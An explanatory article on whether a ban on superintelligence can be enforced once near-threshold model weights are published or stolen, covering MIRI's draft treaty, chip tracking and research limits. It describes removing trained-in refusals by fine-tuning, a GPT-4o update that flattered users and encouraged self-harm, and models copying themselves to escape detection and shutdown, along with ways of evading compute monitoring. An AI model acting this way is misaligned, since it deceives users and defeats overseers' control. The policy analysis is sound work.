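# Open or Stolen Model Weights Near the Superintelligence Threshold and the Enforceability of a Later Ban

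## Model weights, superintelligence bans and the question of timing

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what an artificial intelligence (AI) model does. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. This difference matters for proposed threshold bans, which would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but leave less capable systems legal. If the weights of models just below that threshold have already spread through publication or theft, a great many people may be able to develop those models into superintelligence, and a regulator may not know who they are.

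### How a model gets its weights

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight is the strength of one connection between two units. The weights start with meaningless values. During training, the software feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the network builds internal representations of the patterns in its data over billions or trillions of examples.

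One example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and the finished version in August, and it published a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), along with the weights. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (here, the same as weights) but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage. The network learns to predict how text continues, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts, the workings of computer code and much else. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Researchers measure the size of such a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb allows six of them for each active parameter and each token:

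6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimate is rough and covers pre-training only. To give it a physical size: an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and large training runs get perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would need about four weeks. (Policy proposals often count hardware in H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of one such chip.)

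Post-training is any later training of an existing model. DeepSeek turned the pre-trained network into separate specialists for mathematics, coding, following instructions and working as an agent, which means carrying out long tasks with software tools. It first fine-tuned each specialist, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some criterion of success. DeepSeek then combined the specialists into a single model by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A developer who can send questions to a rival's model can also use distillation to transfer some of that model's ability without seeing its weights.

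Post-training can change a model a great deal. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model that is smaller than its V4-Pro. According to DeepSeek's change log, *更新日志*, the new version had the same structure and size as the April preview and differed only in its post-training. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-GGUF*, a page from Unsloth, a firm that repackages open models, lists scores for both versions. V4-Flash's score rose from 7.3 to 54.4 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, but only from 34.8 to 37.8 without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The new training therefore greatly improved the model's ability to complete tasks but added little to what it could answer from memory and reasoning. Anyone who had downloaded the April weights already had the product of the same pre-training.

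Researchers call a capability latent if a model does not show it at release but later methods can bring it out at modest cost. Whether the jump in V4-Flash qualifies depends on how much the new post-training cost, which DeepSeek's log does not include. An outsider attempting the same post-training would also have lacked DeepSeek's data.

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. It takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or roughly 10¹¹ FLOP per token for V4-Pro. The model would have to generate about a hundred trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as pre-training did. A copy is valuable because its holder gets the result of 10²⁵ operations and needs compute only for running the model and for any further training that seems worthwhile.

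### Open weights and access through a server

A developer can let people use a model while keeping its weights on machines the developer controls. Users most commonly reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model this way.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its code and data are public. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) points out that most open releases come without the full pre-training data and training recipe, which is why many researchers avoid the term "open source" for them. These omissions matter less for a ban on superintelligence than one might expect, because an outsider who cannot repeat the pre-training can still build on the released weights.

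DeepSeek offers V4-Pro both as downloadable weights and through an API. The company sets the terms for API customers. In August 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced new prices, with a discount for off-peak hours, and gave a few days' notice. The company can also end a service. In December 2025, it offered an experimental model, V3.2-Speciale, at a web address that included the closing date, 15 December.

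None of this affects a person who has downloaded the weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, put the August version at 893 gigabytes. That is about half a byte per parameter, because DeepSeek stores most of the parameters at very low precision. The files fit on one ordinary hard drive and take about two hours to download over a gigabit connection. The licence permits nearly any use, including alteration and resale. Unsloth's repackaged copy had 31,590 downloads in a month. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page also offers the model as a trial service, so V4-Pro would keep running elsewhere if DeepSeek shut down its own servers.

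Hardware is the remaining limit, and it matters most for the largest models. Few people own machines that can run a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at a useful speed, let alone retrain it. Smaller models need much less hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that in tests, a single server with four AMD accelerators of a type launched in 2021 ran V4-Flash at about 1,300 tokens a second across 64 simultaneous requests.

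### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer who hosts a model can monitor it for abuse, restrict or cut off users, fix its safeguards and withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which users of the hosting site Hugging Face came to download more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have issued a corrected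 version but could not have made users switch to it.

Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report* rates as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person will look for a copy on another host or a private disk. Licences are a weaker barrier still. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models even though Meta's licence forbade it. Developers cannot rely on safeguards trained into the weights either, since further training can remove them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same three researchers, reports that hundreds of versions with the refusals deliberately removed appeared after the gpt-oss release.

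A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can do whatever someone who downloads open weights can, and the stolen model is likely to be stronger than anything openly available. The developer may not find out about the theft.

There is little dispute that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the safety organisation Concordia AI (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). The framework notes that a developer can always open a closed model later, but that open-weight models "cannot be retroactively closed". It also gives the reasons developers publish anyway: outsiders can audit the model, poorer institutions can do research on it, hospitals and governments can run it without sending data abroad, and a few large firms do not end up controlling the technology.

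### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a threshold ban is a one-sentence statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and published on 22 October 2025. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement later gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

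The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and it lists the fears behind the call, including loss of control, threats to national security and human extinction.

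Both conditions depend on what scientists or the public come to believe, and neither has a date, a test or a body to decide when it has been met. The public condition looks distant for now. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% preferred the status quo. This support for the prohibition is a measure of how far the public is from agreeing to lift it. The scientific condition is complicated by the spread of weights, because scientists might agree that one laboratory's method is safe and controllable without learning anything about what a different holder of similar weights was doing.

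The Statement sets no rules for models below the superintelligence threshold. Its preamble mentions "innovative AI tools" that may bring health and prosperity, so the natural reading is that such tools stay legal. But a person could sign without contradiction whether they wanted strict rules for weaker models or none. The text also contains nothing about publishing weights, guarding them, or enforcement. This is partly because the organisers wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and each added clause would probably have reduced the number of signatures.

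The silence leaves "development" open to two readings. It could cover all work aimed at superintelligence, including training the models that come just before it, or only the step that crosses the threshold. The institute's earlier open letter, from March 2023, did not have this ambiguity because it called for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 already existed, so an observer could at least argue about whether a new system was more powerful, whereas nobody knows in advance where superintelligence begins.

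### Where timing comes in

A precursor model is below the superintelligence threshold but close enough that further work might push it over. Nobody has shown that any present model is one. The idea is urgent because of the open-model lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts this lag at only several months. If it stays that short, the weights of precursor models could be public before governments have agreed on a ban, or soon after.

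If that happens, a ban that begins at superintelligence may be unenforceable, because models just below that threshold would already be widely held. The ban would have to hold against everything anyone can do with those copies until the two conditions are met, which could take decades. The files do not deteriorate, and the methods for working on them improve. Algorithmic progress, which lowers the computation needed to reach a given capability, would continue in every laboratory that the ban left free to study weaker systems. A step that requires a large company in the first year of the ban might be within reach of a small one by the fifth. If governments wait until precursor weights are public, they will have to deal with an unknown number of holders in many countries instead of a handful of developers.

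People who agree that release is irreversible disagree about whether it creates this problem. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

Those who do see a problem want governments to control precursor weights early, before they are published or stolen. They include supporters of the tiered scheme in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, which would bar open release of the most capable systems. Others hold that governments can enforce a ban by controlling computing power instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that takes this approach, which it describes in its *Summary*. Defenders of open release answer that developers should remain free to publish weights until somebody has shown that doing so is dangerous.

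## The case for controlling precursor models before a ban is needed

People who want early control of precursor weights believe that a threshold ban could fail even if every government signed it and meant it. By the time the ban applied, the means of breaking it would be on private disks. Their reasoning comes from a draft treaty, several forum posts and the comments beneath them. Assembled, it has five premises:

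1. A threshold ban leaves precursor models legal, so developers will go on building them.
2. Somebody will publish or steal the weights of at least one.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. While the ban lasts, many holders of those copies will become able to take the remaining step to superintelligence.
5. Regulators cannot watch all of the holders.

If all five are true, the ban eventually fails, and governments can prevent that only by acting before the weights get out.

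### Which premises are facts

Only one premise, that copies cannot be recalled, is simply a fact. Precursor models would be legal by definition, since a threshold ban prohibits only models that reach the threshold. The claim that developers would build them is a forecast, though a fairly safe one, because a model just short of superintelligence would be the most valuable AI product anyone could lawfully sell.

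Past experience gives good support to the forecast that a precursor model's weights will be published or stolen. Several companies publish models that are months behind the best closed ones, and SemiAnalysis, in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, found that each generation of open models took half as long as the previous one to catch up. But none of these companies has yet had to decide whether to publish a model it believed to be one step from superintelligence, and some might keep such a model to themselves.

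The claim that many holders could take the remaining step is the least certain of the five. It depends on the scale of work that step requires, as a commenter on Andrew Dickson's *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ...* (2025) explained. A $30 billion training run needs a large building full of expensive chips, so frightened governments could find and stop it, much as they can detect uranium enrichment. But a $4,500 fine-tune had just brought a very small model level with frontier systems at high school mathematics, and the commenter had no good answer for how to stop work on that scale. If the last step to superintelligence resembles the training run, few holders can take it and the ban may survive.

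Whether regulators can watch the holders depends on the same unknown. They might be able to track a few thousand large data centres for decades, but tracking every office with a rack of chips would require surveillance that most countries would now reject.

One success anywhere would be enough to defeat the ban, which is why supporters of early control care so much about the number of holders. Suppose that 1,000 groups hold the weights and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching superintelligence in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

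1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% a year, or about 63% over ten years.

These inputs are invented, and real groups would not be independent, because they would copy one another's methods. The calculation still shows that a ban could fail even if each group had almost no chance of breaking it.

### Halting before dangerous models exist

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty with a commentary. Its first answer to the question "Why not wait and pause later?" is that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities. A government that plans to stop at the last safe moment will not know when that moment has come.

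Scher and colleagues' main argument is that until someone has trained a dangerous model, a regulator only needs to control training, which at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, the regulator must also control inference, which they expect to require more invasive measures.

The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, partly because individuals rarely own that much hardware (about $500,000 worth in 2025). But a cluster of that size could already hold one of the strongest open-weight models. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 893. If running V4-Pro were dangerous in itself, inspectors would need to find every group of a dozen H100s, which would be much more invasive than the monitoring in the draft.

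The passage adds that a model able to automate much of AI research would create the same difficulty without being superintelligent. Its holders could use it to find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for the hardware that the treaty denied them. They would not need a forbidden training run until the very end, and by then it might be small. This is the treaty's most direct support for the premise that holders could take the remaining step, and it is why Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone builds such systems. They also expect delay to spread more chips around the world and give governments time to build secret facilities, which they think probably do not yet exist on a large scale.

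The draft also settles an ambiguity in the Statement on Superintelligence, which would prohibit "development" without defining it. Under the draft, parties would promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and the definition of dangerous activities includes "precursor steps". Anyone who trained beyond the limits without permission would be presumed to be building superintelligence, so an inspector would not have to prove the developer's intent.

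This argument supports restricting training, which is stricter than controlling weights. A government could accept the argument and still let a few companies train precursor models under guard, as long as they never published them. That would preserve more of the benefit, but the ban would then depend on the companies' security. Halting training removes that dependence because it leaves no new precursor models to steal. It also gives up every model that would have turned out to be harmless, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan forgoes beneficial capabilities.

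### One willing publisher is enough

The draft treaty assumes that the United States and China have agreed to stop, while Andrew Dickson, who has written a series of posts on the forum LessWrong about the risks of open models, assumes no agreement of any kind.

Many safety researchers have assumed that signs of a model escaping human control would appear first in laboratories' strongest closed models, and that the world would then have time to stop the release of open models with the same abilities. Dickson doubts every step of this. A laboratory might not disclose the signs. Researchers disagree about what would count as a serious warning, so a report might not produce agreement. Other developers might keep releasing open models anyway, and no government has committed to stopping them.

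The third of these doubts matters most for a ban. Once one powerful model is open, the public faces roughly the same risk as if every model of that class were open. Partial restraint therefore helps much less than it does with carbon emissions, where each country's cut does some good. Nine out of ten developers could keep their weights private and still achieve very little if the tenth released its own.

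A rule that bound the tenth developer would have to apply almost everywhere, or the work would move to places the rule didn't cover. Governments usually need years to negotiate such a rule. If they began when the first warning came, they would have as long as the open-model lag, which Dickson (2026) puts at 6 to 12 months in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*.

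Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Dickson that some minor laboratory might well publish the equivalent of a February 2027 frontier model in 2028. But by then, he thought, "an army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military, and would probably discover any terrorist group using the open model to build a weapon. On this view, the leaders stay far enough ahead to contain the models that follow.

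A supporter of a threshold ban cannot use this reply, whatever its merits in a race, because the ban exists to prevent the army of superintelligences. It would hold the leaders at the threshold while everyone else caught up, until the strongest lawful defender had little advantage over the strongest unlawful holder. Dickson makes the related point that if AI development slows, dangers that need less capability, such as engineered viruses, may increase because people have "longer to wait for the superintelligent AI policeman to arrive". A ban without control of precursor weights would be this kind of slowdown.

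Dickson does not conclude that governments should restrict open models. The 2026 post calls them an important public good, and each post in the series opens by disclaiming support for regulating them today. Dickson also doubts that global restrictions can be achieved quickly. This is as much a problem for early control as for late control, since both need the same slow diplomacy. The only advantage of starting early is that diplomats would have more time and fewer parties to deal with.

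### Where a precursor begins

Controlling precursor models early requires a rule for which models count as precursors. In 2025, two commenters on Dickson's first post disagreed about whether to define precursors by what they can do or by what went into them.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the founder of the French Center for AI Safety, thought the only sensible policy for open models was to avoid releasing any that could do AI research and development "in the wild", and that the natural place to stop was just before full autonomous replication and adaptation. A system with this ability can copy itself to new computers, pay for them, and change enough to escape detection and shutdown.

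Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, had already called for a nonproliferation treaty on these grounds. To replicate, a model would have to open an account with a cloud provider, rent a machine, install its own weights and start running again. If a suitable chip costs a dollar an hour, a lot depends on whether the model can earn that much. Shutting down the cloud providers would not end the process, because the original weights would be on file-sharing networks and anyone could restart it. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% if a model reached full adaptation, including the ability to hide, but did not expect the first such models to be fatal.

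Vladimir Nesov replied that a threshold based on capability comes too late, because a model's weights can support abilities it does not show at release. His example was Llama-3-405B, a large model that Meta published in July 2024. At that time outsiders had no cheap way to make it reason through a problem at length. In February 2025 researchers published just 1,000 worked reasoning examples, and fine-tuning on them could turn the old weights into a reasoning model at very low cost. Even a careful evaluator could have missed this in July 2024, because the method did not yet exist.

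The argument goes back to Nesov (2024), in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, written two days after OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length. Nesov predicted that companies would decide whether to publish the next generation of weights before people outside the leading laboratories had learned to add o1's kind of training. Independent evaluations would reassure the companies, but a few months later, with that training added, the same weights would exceed every threshold the evaluations had covered.

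Nesov therefore wanted to measure proliferation by training compute and by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Both indicate how much capability pre-training has put into the weights, even if no one yet knows how to elicit it.

Segerie answered as a campaigner, considering which limits policymakers might adopt. Segerie argued that perplexity "will never be fashionable" among them. Training compute might be, but a limit low enough to be useful would cover Llama 3, which was already widely available. The remaining option was to draw the line at full replication and adaptation and hope that models at that line would still be well short of being able to take over, as Segerie thought they would be.

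Nesov has the stronger argument on the technical question. Anyone who judged the April weights of DeepSeek's V4-Flash by their April score in software engineering would have badly underestimated what DeepSeek could get out of them with new post-training. Capability thresholds are also hard to apply. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that Anthropic supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", and that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. A developer could meet Anthropic's condition on the day of release and fail it a year later with the same weights.

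The ability to do AI research is no easier to define. In August 2026, Import AI (2026) reported that Locus, an automated research system, scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI can improve an open-weight model. That score falls between no autonomy and full autonomy, and a regulator would have to decide how much autonomy to allow. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system could improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance, and finds the criteria for meaningful approval unclear. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Segerie announced in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, faced the same problem. Its red line on self-improvement was meant to catch the precursors of superintelligence, but one reader objected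 that a company could keep a human in the loop merely to rubber-stamp the AI's decisions.

Llama 3 supports Nesov's argument less than it first appears to, though. Nesov conceded that its latent reasoning ability hardly mattered in practice, because DeepSeek had meanwhile published R1, a reasoning model that was much cheaper to run. Few people bother to improve old models while better ones keep appearing. But under a ban there would be no stronger releases to wait for, so everyone who wanted more capability would work on the best weights already in circulation, possibly for decades.

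Training compute is also an imperfect measure, because a newer model can be stronger despite using less of it. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3-405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train on 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took less than a third of that and is a far stronger model. A limit set in 2024 just below Llama 3's compute would have allowed V4-Pro in 2026. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can at least estimate compute in advance, and an inspector can check it.

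### What early control would demand

Supporters of this position ask governments for three things. The most visible is a limit on release, under which a developer could sell access to a model above some trigger but could not publish its weights. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. They propose tiers in which openness depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, with the burden of proof on the developer. To meet Nesov's objection, the developer would also have to show that the model would stay safe after other people modified it with methods that have not been invented yet. It is hard to see what evidence could show that, so requiring proof might amount to prohibiting the open release of the largest models.

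A limit on release also needs security requirements for the weights that stay private. Without them, the limit would mainly change how weights spread, and it would make theft more rewarding because thieves could no longer wait for an open model of the same strength. The requirements would have to apply from the training stage, because developers save copies of a model during training and a late copy is nearly as useful as the finished one. They would have to cover contractors and cloud companies as well as the developer's own staff.

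The trigger must also be far enough below superintelligence to allow for any improvements that holders of the weights might make during the ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over a ten-year ban, that compounds to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The estimate concerns training from scratch, so it is only a loose guide to what people could do with existing weights, but no government is likely to accept a margin close to that size. Early control therefore also depends on either slowing research into better methods or repeatedly lowering the trigger. The draft treaty provides for both by restricting research on AI algorithms and letting a technical body change the limits, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

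### Models that are already published

Segerie's question about how to ban Llama 3 is the obvious objection to a low trigger. The draft treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had already passed that figure by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. V4-Pro has since exceeded it by a factor of roughly ten.

Some arms treaties have set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the Americans and the Soviets each give up more than 4,000 warheads. A similar limit on AI models would be harder to enforce because, unlike battleships, model weights can exist in an unknown number of copies, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

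A supporter of early control can accept that published models can no longer be controlled and still want to stop the next ones. A would-be violator would start from the best model available, and each stronger release brings that starting point closer to superintelligence. A rule could leave models already in circulation alone and bar the publication of anything more capable. This would help if today's open models are still well short of being precursors, but it would come too late if they are not, and nobody can currently tell which is the case. More than two years of public work on Llama 3 have not produced superintelligence, but this is only mildly reassuring because people quickly abandoned it for newer models.

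Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, but they think governments can stop people from modifying them heavily. The draft counts any further training of a pre-existing model as post-training and prohibits it above 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro.

That limit would catch a large company's effort to push an old model forward, but not the case that worried Nesov. If each of the 1,000 reasoning examples is 10,000 tokens long and training goes through the set five times, fine-tuning Llama-3-405B on them would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly an eight-hundredth of the post-training limit. Nobody would have to report this training, because it is also far below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would begin under the draft.

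## The case that controlling computing power can still work after weights spread

MIRI's drafters know that small fine-tunes would escape their treaty, but they expect it to work anyway, because someone with a copy of the weights and a few chips still lacks most of what it takes to build a much stronger model. If they are right, governments could still enforce a ban after failing to contain a set of weights, by finding the world's AI chips and monitoring how their owners use them.

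### What a holder of weights still lacks

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this case briefly in a footnote in August 2026. He had objected to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to make its work open. Critics at that time imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory. They did not yet know how much would depend on training and computing power. Alexander wrote that, as it turned out, people with open weights "can use it but not improve upon it".

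Read literally, the footnote is wrong. The reasoning examples that could upgrade Llama-3-405B cost very little to apply, and V4-Flash improved enormously between April and July 2026 with the same pre-training. The footnote is more plausible as a claim about scale. A frontier laboratory runs thousands of experiments to find better methods, then spends months of a large data centre's time on a new model that uses them. Someone who downloads the weights gets the resulting model but not the means to make the next one. Even the V4-Flash improvement came from DeepSeek, a developer with its own data, staff and chips.

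Alexander was describing the present. For a ban to work, what he described must stay true for as long as the ban lasts. The draft treaty is the most detailed attempt to keep it true.

### Sorting training runs by size

The draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without reporting it. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute before starting. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can request copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

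These limits are much lower than the thresholds in current law. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. One reader of MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. But those laws impose duties on developers who exceed the thresholds, whereas the draft would ban training runs above its limits.

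Scher and colleagues aim only to prevent large modifications to existing models, and their separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is generous. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, a developer could train DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 340 billion more tokens before reaching it. The developer would not have to report the first 34 billion, which is hundreds of times more text than a fine-tune on 1,000 long reasoning examples uses. The limit also applies to each run separately, so negotiators would have to settle whether ten successive runs on the same weights count as one.

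The drafters therefore assume that nobody can turn existing weights into a superintelligence within that allowance. Their only evidence is that models trained with so little compute have been harmless so far. This is somewhat reassuring about small models trained from scratch, but much less so about large models that someone else has already trained.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot enforce FLOP limits if they do not know where the chips are. The draft requires owners to keep every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. It sets the threshold there partly because a cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would still own their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their registers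 every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

Large clusters are hard to hide. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with several hundred thousand of them uses as much as a small city and needs transmission lines that show up on satellite images. Inspectors could visit other sites with a similar appetite for electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them. A hundred chips in an office building give no such sign. The drafters' schedule reflects the difference:

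| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to register all of them | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 1 day | Satellite images, sales records, inspections |
| Over 1,000 | 10 days | Sales records, inspections, interviews with technicians |
| Over 100 | 100 days | Inspections, payments to owners, sting operations |
| 16 to 100 | 2 years | Mandatory reporting, payments to owners, black-market monitoring |

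The treaty text gives governments only 120 days to find everything, a deadline they would probably miss, judging by the schedule. MIRI has since written that the 16-chip threshold "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

The supply of new chips is much easier to watch. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips use. Under the draft, a factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips, and the United States and China could cap how many are made each year. China's efforts to build its own supply chain would gradually loosen this bottleneck, although China's membership of the agreement would matter more than its factories.

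Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. These were a small share of the world's chips, but the danger depends on the absolute number that escape monitoring. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster that big, but they would have to find it before its owners used it.

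An evader might also divide the work among many small sites. The draft always prohibited this, but a prohibition does not ensure detection. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced an amendment to make such evasion harder by also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI expects chip tracking, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to catch most of the rest, since a secret network would need many technicians, any one of whom could report it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still fits in a cluster under the new limit, so the amendment restricts training much more than use.

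### Telling training from use

Declared chips could keep running existing AI services. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish lawful inference from unlawful training, often in a rival power's data centre. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that allow only inference. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

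Tools for verifying what chips are being used for are improving. In July 2026 MIRI summarised several new papers on verification. One describes software that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on it. Another shows that an auditor can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, which leaves a cheating operator less room to disguise one computation as another. But the tools depend on distinguishing training from inference, and reinforcement learning blurs that distinction because much of its computation is inference, used to generate attempts that are then scored.

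A deeper weakness is that the draft leaves the chips in existence. If a government expelled the inspectors, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could carry out a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about three hours and match the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, so that a government that wanted to break out would need perhaps a decade to rebuild them. They rejected this because it would deprive the world of all the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on deterrence instead. The draft permits sanctions, sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. These measures may deter a government with a lot to lose, but they do little about a small group that nobody has noticed.

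### Restricting research

Limits on compute would become ineffective if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. The draft would therefore restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, new ways to manufacture AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body would classify each project as banned or controlled. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

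Scher and colleagues call this kind of restriction "normally a bad idea" but defend it as unavoidable. They argue that it is feasible because few people do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, place auditors in their organisations and pay them to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. They also cite American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated certain information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.

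The wider pool of people with AI knowledge is a greater concern. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the drafters guess that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a project on an entirely different approach to machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Nuclear secrecy had an advantage because a physicist still needed uranium to test a forbidden idea, whereas someone with an idea for fine-tuning can try it on an open model the same day.

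Published weights threaten the research restrictions more than any other part of the scheme. Inspectors can use interviews and employment records to monitor human researchers, but if a downloaded model can do competent AI research, its owner can have the work done without hiring anyone who might talk to an inspector. MIRI acknowledges that research limits would be harder to verify if this ability spread widely. The limits also do not cover everything that makes a model more useful, because the draft's definition of training methods leaves out techniques such as prompting, which get better results without changing the weights. The technical body would watch for such advances and could respond by lowering the training limits, reducing the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or widening the research restrictions.

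### Chips as the new uranium

Support for chip controls goes well beyond those who want a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours them, and they are central to the proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper's chapter on nonproliferation proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Exporters would need licences, officials would track where each chip went, and locks in the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could stop it from working in the wrong hands.

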